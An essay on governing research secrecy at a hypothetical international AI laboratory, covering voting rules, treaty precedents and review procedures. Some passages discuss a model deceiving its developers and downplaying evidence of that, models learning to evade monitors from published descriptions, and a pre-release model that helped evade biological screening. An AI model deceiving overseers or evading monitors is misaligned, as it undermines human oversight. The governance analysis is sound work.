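When dangerous findings are rare, even careful reviewers will mostly withhold harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 findings a year, 10 of them dangerous, and its reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly withhold only a tenth of the harmless ones. They will withhold 108 findings, of which 99 are harmless. Reviewers who want to avoid blame will tend to withhold even more, because a dangerous finding they miss may cause a scandal, while nobody will notice the effects of withholding a harmless one.

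Such mistakes can last for years under American patent secrecy. The House committee found that between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force in most years from the late 1950s to the late 1970s. Congress had let orders continue without review during the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, which for this purpose lasted until 1979. No court had ever examined whether an order was justified. The Air Force declassified one kind of radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the order on its patent application stayed in place until 1975. Davida's order ended quickly because he and his university protested publicly, which staff at a secret laboratory could not do.

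Good decisions can be just as hard to recognise. When Pegram asked Fermi to keep the graphite figure secret, neither could know what German physicists would get wrong. Evidence of their mistake came after the war, from captured German reports. A laboratory that withheld an AI training method might wait as long to learn whether a hidden project had needed it. Until then, its reviewers would have little evidence to help them judge the next method.

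## Who would decide in a laboratory that belongs to many states?

Several governments would own everything a single international laboratory discovered, and they would often disagree about what to release. MIRI's proposed treaty contains the fullest draft rules on restricting AI research, but it would halt the most advanced AI development instead of handing it to a laboratory.

### MIRI's Research Controls division

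Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways of training outside monitored sites, or of getting round the limits on training compute
- better ways of making AI chips
- better chip designs

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays free if it does not advance general ability.

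A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and open it to the division for review. They would ban "prohibited" research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A professor who taught a prohibited training method would put their government in breach of the treaty, just as a company that used the method would.

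The division could also move the boundary between the classes or change what counts as restricted. Each country would send it a representative, and researchers, companies and governments could ask it for rulings. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first two members, could each block approval, which would give them more power over the boundary than the other countries represented in the division. Scher and colleagues do not explain how the representatives would vote.

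Under a halt, nobody could lawfully do prohibited research, so the division would rarely have new results to release. A single laboratory would do such research every day, so it would need a third class for work that only its own staff may do, and rules for moving results out of that class.

The laboratory could also adopt, unchanged, MIRI's proposal that training runs above 10²² FLOP use only techniques on an approved list. Publishing this list would reveal only methods that everyone may already use, whereas a public list of prohibited methods would show violators what is worth trying. The laboratory could add to the approved list whenever it published a method. The drawback is that an outside inventor who wanted to use a new technique in a large run would have to disclose it to get approval.

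### Votes on weights and tiers of access

Forethought's project would build advanced AI, so its voting rule for releasing model weights is closer to what a laboratory needs. A release would require two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block it by itself.

Forethought does not specify whether unsold shares count towards the total vote, which affects who could force a release. If they count, the nine founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, barely over the two thirds needed, so almost any founder could block a release until later members bought in. If only the founders' shares count, the United States has 78 per cent and could release the weights alone. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty text omits that condition.

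In *CERN for AI*, CFG's proposal for a European laboratory, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues rely less on votes. The laboratory would have two tiers of security based on RAND's levels. The lower tier would resist attackers with budgets of up to about $10,000, and the upper tier those with $1 million to $10 million. Interpretability and most applied research would go in the lower tier, where companies could take part. Models that exceeded a danger threshold would go in the upper tier, and improvements to algorithms would get similar protection.

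A government that wanted upper-tier research would first have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Failing to meet them would be a fairer reason for excluding a member than politics, because an auditor can check compliance and the government can fix any shortcomings. The standards would still favour rich countries, unless the others could read the material at the laboratory. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki propose sharing data sets and research with participating companies as well as countries. At a single international laboratory, that would add many readers to each members-only release.

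Juijn and colleagues also want a special unit in the upper tier to assess dangers, including deceptive behaviour by models, and report them to the governments concerned. It would be independent of regulators, so that companies would be less afraid to report accidents to it. The tiers are poorly suited to unexpected discoveries. An interpretability team in the lower tier might accidentally find a much cheaper way to train models, and by then its company partners might already have seen it.

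### How treaty bodies handle shared secrets

Euratom, the European nuclear community that six countries founded in 1957, has a rule for deciding how secret to keep findings from its own research. If the European Commission thinks that releasing a finding could harm a member state's defence, it gives the finding a provisional secrecy grade and sends it to all the member states. They have three months to request a grade, and the strictest one requested then applies. The Council, which represents the governments, can lower the grade later, but only by a unanimous vote.

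Under Euratom's rule, one government can keep a finding from the public against the wishes of all the others. If they object, the dispute goes to the Council, where the same government can block them. The Court of Justice can rule on whether officials followed the treaty, but it would probably hesitate to overrule a government about its own defence. The rule has probably caused little trouble because Euratom's research is mostly civilian. A single international AI laboratory would have to use such a rule much more often.

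The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a state block the publication of confidential information about itself. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants, whose owners have trade secrets. Information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the OPCW's director-general thinks disclosure would do damage. The OPCW needs that state's consent to publish anything beyond general summaries of the information. Other members still routinely receive the data they need to judge whether everyone is complying.

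A special commission considers disputes between a state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. It has 20 members, four from each of five regional groups. Staff who think the organisation is hiding a scientific disagreement cannot take their case to it. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal engineering assessment that disagreed with the OPCW's published report on a chemical attack at Douma, in Syria. The director-general ordered an inquiry, which found that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. The inquiry dealt with the leak and could not settle the engineering argument, which governments hostile to the report continued to use. Staff at an AI laboratory who disagreed about a safety result would need somewhere other than the press to take their disagreement.

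The third party rule between intelligence services goes further, because the supplier can block release indefinitely. Scher and colleagues note that the rule may keep information even from oversight bodies. Usually nobody outside the supplying service judges disputes over release. In 2010, however, the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs about how American officials had treated Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, although the British foreign secretary had argued that the United States might share less intelligence in future. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

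The laboratory would struggle to apply the third party rule because it would combine material from many countries. If Germany supplied samples of malicious code and the laboratory used them to build a better monitor, Germany might claim control over the monitor as well as the samples. The founding treaty could prevent this by limiting a supplier's control to the material it supplied and anything that would reveal that material.

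### What a veto protects

A veto favours whatever outcome applies by default when governments cannot agree. In MIRI's draft, an emergency restriction lapses without agreement, so a veto would loosen the rules. But a laboratory's findings start out inside it, so vetoes would push strongly towards secrecy if every member had to consent before a finding could be released.

Suppose nine governments vote independently, and each objects to 10 per cent of harmless findings and 60 per cent of dangerous ones. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the voting rule matters.

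| Votes needed for release | Harmless findings released | Dangerous findings released |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 39% | 0.03% |
| Six of nine | 99% | 10% |
| Five of nine | 99.9% | 27% |

If the laboratory produced 990 harmless findings and 10 dangerous ones a year, requiring a unanimous vote to publish would keep about 600 harmless findings secret and release almost none of the dangerous ones. Requiring six votes would withhold about eight harmless findings and release one dangerous one. A simple majority would release two or three dangerous ones. With 20 members, unanimity would release only 12 per cent of harmless findings.

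Governments do not vote independently. Allies follow one another, and a powerful member can put pressure on the rest, so real majorities would be less reliable than these. Anyone who thinks a single dangerous release could kill millions of people may also prefer to lose the 600 harmless findings. For most findings, though, the harm is much smaller, and a six-vote rule seems better than either extreme.

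NATO often uses a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline, so a government with no opinion doesn't block it. The laboratory could combine this with the six-vote rule and publish a finding unless four of the nine members objected in time.

A state sometimes has a good reason to object alone, for instance when a paper would expose a weakness in its power grid. The laboratory could let that state delay publication for 90 days while it made repairs, but not block the paper permanently.

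### Five possible judges

The laboratory's scientists would understand a finding best, but they might not agree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a study in which experienced AI safety researchers compared proposals for safety research. Before any discussion, they agreed only about 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. After they discussed their differences in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some of the early disagreement came from people misreading a proposal. The researchers were judging quality, not danger, but the result suggests that a single reviewer's opinion is weak evidence and that reviewers should discuss a finding before they vote on it.

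A director could decide faster than a committee, and it would be clear who was responsible. But a director depends on the governments that appoint him or her. In April 2002 the OPCW's members voted to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but the OPCW had already replaced him. Under MIRI's proposal, the technical head would serve four years, renewable once by the Executive Council, and so would have a reason not to offend the American or Chinese government. A single long term would give a director more freedom to release bad news.

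A board of states has the best claim to decide how much risk to accept, since its members' citizens would bear that risk. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a method works on small models. Its members might also trade votes on publication for votes on other matters, such as where to build the next data centre.

Independent experts can answer technical questions with less at stake, and they may not need to see everything. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights were loaded into a sealed part of Google's computers. The weights and questions stayed confidential during the test, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. Independent experts could check a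 claim about a single laboratory's secret model in much the same way. However, the method is new and the model tested was small. The method suits claims that a set of questions can settle, which excludes many judgements about danger.

National security agencies know the most about what secret projects have already discovered, and the case for withholding a finding often depends on that. But they get blamed for leaks and seldom for research that secrecy holds back. If the agencies of a dozen countries each had a vote, the laboratory would probably end up with something close to Euratom's rule, with the most cautious agency deciding for all of them.

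The best arrangement is probably for outside experts to work out what a finding could do, using facts from the agencies, and for the states to decide whether to accept the risk. In an emergency, the director could stop a release for up to a few weeks.

### When AI agents write most of the findings

No committee could read everything that a large group of AI agents might produce. If the agents made 50,000 findings a year and each took four hours to review carefully, the laboratory would need about 120 full-time reviewers, or twice as many if two people read each finding.

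AI models could do the first reading, but there is little evidence yet that they judge research well. To test them, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had expressed clear preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other experts. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

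Models also do worse than people at proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, found the AI proposals weakest in their chance of success and closest to the human papers in presentation. A reviewer at the laboratory could therefore expect many well-written but wrong findings, and could not judge from the writing which ones deserve attention.

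Neither study tested a model's judgment of whether publishing something would be dangerous. This judgment may be harder, because it depends on what strangers will do with the result, and nobody can check the answer for years. It may be easier in routine cases, since a model can quickly compare a paper with a list of restricted subjects.

Even a good filter would miss dangerous findings at this scale. If 1 per cent of the 50,000 findings were dangerous and an AI reviewer caught nine in ten of them, 50 dangerous findings a year would be published without a person having read them. The laboratory could reduce the number by reviewing research questions before the agents start work. Each finding would then start with the secrecy grade of its question, and people would read only requests to lower that grade. This would withhold much harmless work, but it would be feasible.

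The laboratory also should not let a model judge research about that model, because a model that deceives its developers might well mark evidence of the deception as unimportant.

Whether to release tools that produce research needs a separate decision. Anthropic has released the system that its AI agents used for alignment research, so that others can use it to align their own models. If a single international laboratory released a similar system for capability research, outsiders could use it to generate findings that the laboratory's reviewers would never see.

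### Four findings under one procedure

The pieces above could fit together in a procedure like this one, in which the exact times matter less than having some:

1. The authors register the finding and propose how to release it.
2. Two reviewers, one from the laboratory and one from outside, have 30 days to judge what outsiders could do with it below the ceiling on training compute, how soon they would find it anyway, and who needs it for protection.
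3. If both reviewers favour release, the finding comes out unless four of nine member states object within another 30 days.
4. If either reviewer has doubts, it stays secret until outside experts have reported and six of nine states vote to release it. The states look at it again at least once a year.
5. Evidence that the laboratory or one of its models has misbehaved goes to every member state within three days, before any review.

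The table applies the procedure to four imaginary findings.

| Finding | Release choice | Audience | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Publish the weights and test results | Everyone | Up to 60 days |
| Method that cuts training compute tenfold | Classify the method, disclose the size of the gain to members | A small group of laboratory staff | No release date, yearly review |
| Interpretability tool | Members-only release, then publication without some reserved tests | Members and independent checkers, later everyone | 90 days before publication |
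| Test showing that the laboratory's own model deceives | Full results to members, redacted public summary | Member states, then everyone | 3 days for members, 30 for the public |

MIRI's draft would leave research on the weather model unrestricted, as would nearly anyone. Better storm warnings save lives, and a model that predicts only the weather is little use for building other AI. The strongest objection is that if engineers trained the model with the secret tenfold method, the training code would reveal that method, and skilled readers might learn something from the weights as well. The laboratory could leave out the training code, or retrain the model with public methods if the outside reviewer thought the weights revealed too much.

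By the earlier calculation, publishing the tenfold method would save outsiders about two years if their own methods improve threefold a year, and almost six if they improve 1.5-fold. Member states would need to know that such a gain is possible, though not how the method works, because they might have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and look for smaller groups of chips.

The strongest objection to keeping a training method secret is that governments would have to impose tighter limits on their own universities and companies because of evidence they could not examine. A suspicious member might think the host country had exaggerated the method's gains to hold back foreign competitors. The laboratory could partly address this suspicion by letting members' experts compare training with and without the method on a sealed computer that showed only the results. Even so, the few people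 who knew the method would have a large advantage if the treaty collapsed.

Juijn and colleagues would put the interpretability tool in the open tier. A short delay before publication would let the laboratory's model designers look for capability side effects and its safety staff set aside some tests to keep unpublished. Checkers and member states could use the tool during the delay.

One argument against publication is that future models could learn about the tool from the paper, because developers train models on enormous collections of public text. A model trained on a description of its monitors might be better at avoiding them. The laboratory could remove the paper from its own training data, but it could not make other developers do the same. The laboratory should probably still publish the tool, because people who run permitted models need ways to check them, but the reserved tests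 are more important than they first appear.

The laboratory would have the strongest motive to hide a test showing deception, so neither the director nor a vote should be able to stop the finding from reaching member states. The public could wait a little longer for the details. A recent case at OpenAI shows that a short delay can work. Outside testers found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. They reported this privately, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) appeared on 2 December, 33 days after the testers delivered their preliminary findings.

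OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a public section headed "Blocker Deception", so even a company with competitors will publish on deception by its own model. A sole laboratory should publish its public summary after 30 days even if the problem isn't fixed, because deception may take years to fix. It could leave out the exact prompts until the problem is fixed.

The strongest objection to such speed is that early results are often wrong. A model might seem to deceive because it misunderstood a question, and a false alarm could cause a political crisis or persuade a member to leave the treaty. A second team should repeat the test during the 30 days. But member states should hear about the first result before the repeat is finished, because they may be using the model to run hospitals or defend their networks.

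### Time limits, appeals and a public register

AI findings probably need shorter secrecy terms than most state secrets. American officials who classify a document usually set an expiry date within ten years, and can extend secrecy to 25 years or more. If AI progress is threefold each year, outsiders would make a tenfold gain by other means in about two years. Keeping a method secret may then protect very little, while the laboratory still pays to guard it and misses out on criticism of it.

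Fixed expiry dates would still be risky for the most dangerous findings. Suppose secrecy ended after five years unless five of nine governments voted to extend it. At the voting rates used above, 27 per cent of dangerous findings would then become public. Member states could accept this for findings that would do limited harm, and require a vote in favour before releasing the rest.

Appeals should go to people who did not make the original decision. In the United States, a panel drawn from several agencies hears appeals from people who were refused documents. In most cases, it has released at least part of what the original agency withheld, which suggests that agencies are often too cautious about their own documents. The laboratory's appeal body could include judges as well as scientists, and hear from authors, member states and outside researchers. It should also have a deadline, because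 a researcher gains little from winning an appeal after four years.

Outsiders can appeal against secrecy only if they know that a finding has been withheld. A public register could list each withheld finding by number, with its hash, the date, the general reason for secrecy, the next review date and how each state voted. Titles would reveal too much, and narrow subjects might too, because a sudden cluster of entries under "training methods" would show researchers on a hidden project where to look. The laboratory could use a few broad categories and update the register every three months.

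Member states would also have to agree that nobody can keep an entry off the list. European Union law lets the originator of a highly sensitive document decide whether it may appear in the public register. If the laboratory copied this rule, its register would omit any highly sensitive document whose originator wanted to hide its existence.

The appeal body could use the register to check the reviewers. In the previous section's invented example, 99 of 108 withheld findings were harmless. If the appeal body examined ten random entries in full each year, it would find about nine that should have been published. It would quickly learn that the reviewers were too cautious, which they would be unlikely to notice themselves.

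A register cannot include findings that a team never files, so the laboratory would depend on its staff to report them. Under MAGIC's secrecy agreements, staff could go to prison for telling the wrong person. By contrast, MIRI's draft would void any contract that stopped people from reporting serious dangers or breaches of the treaty to the treaty's authorities or a member government. It would also offer asylum to those who reported them and to their families.
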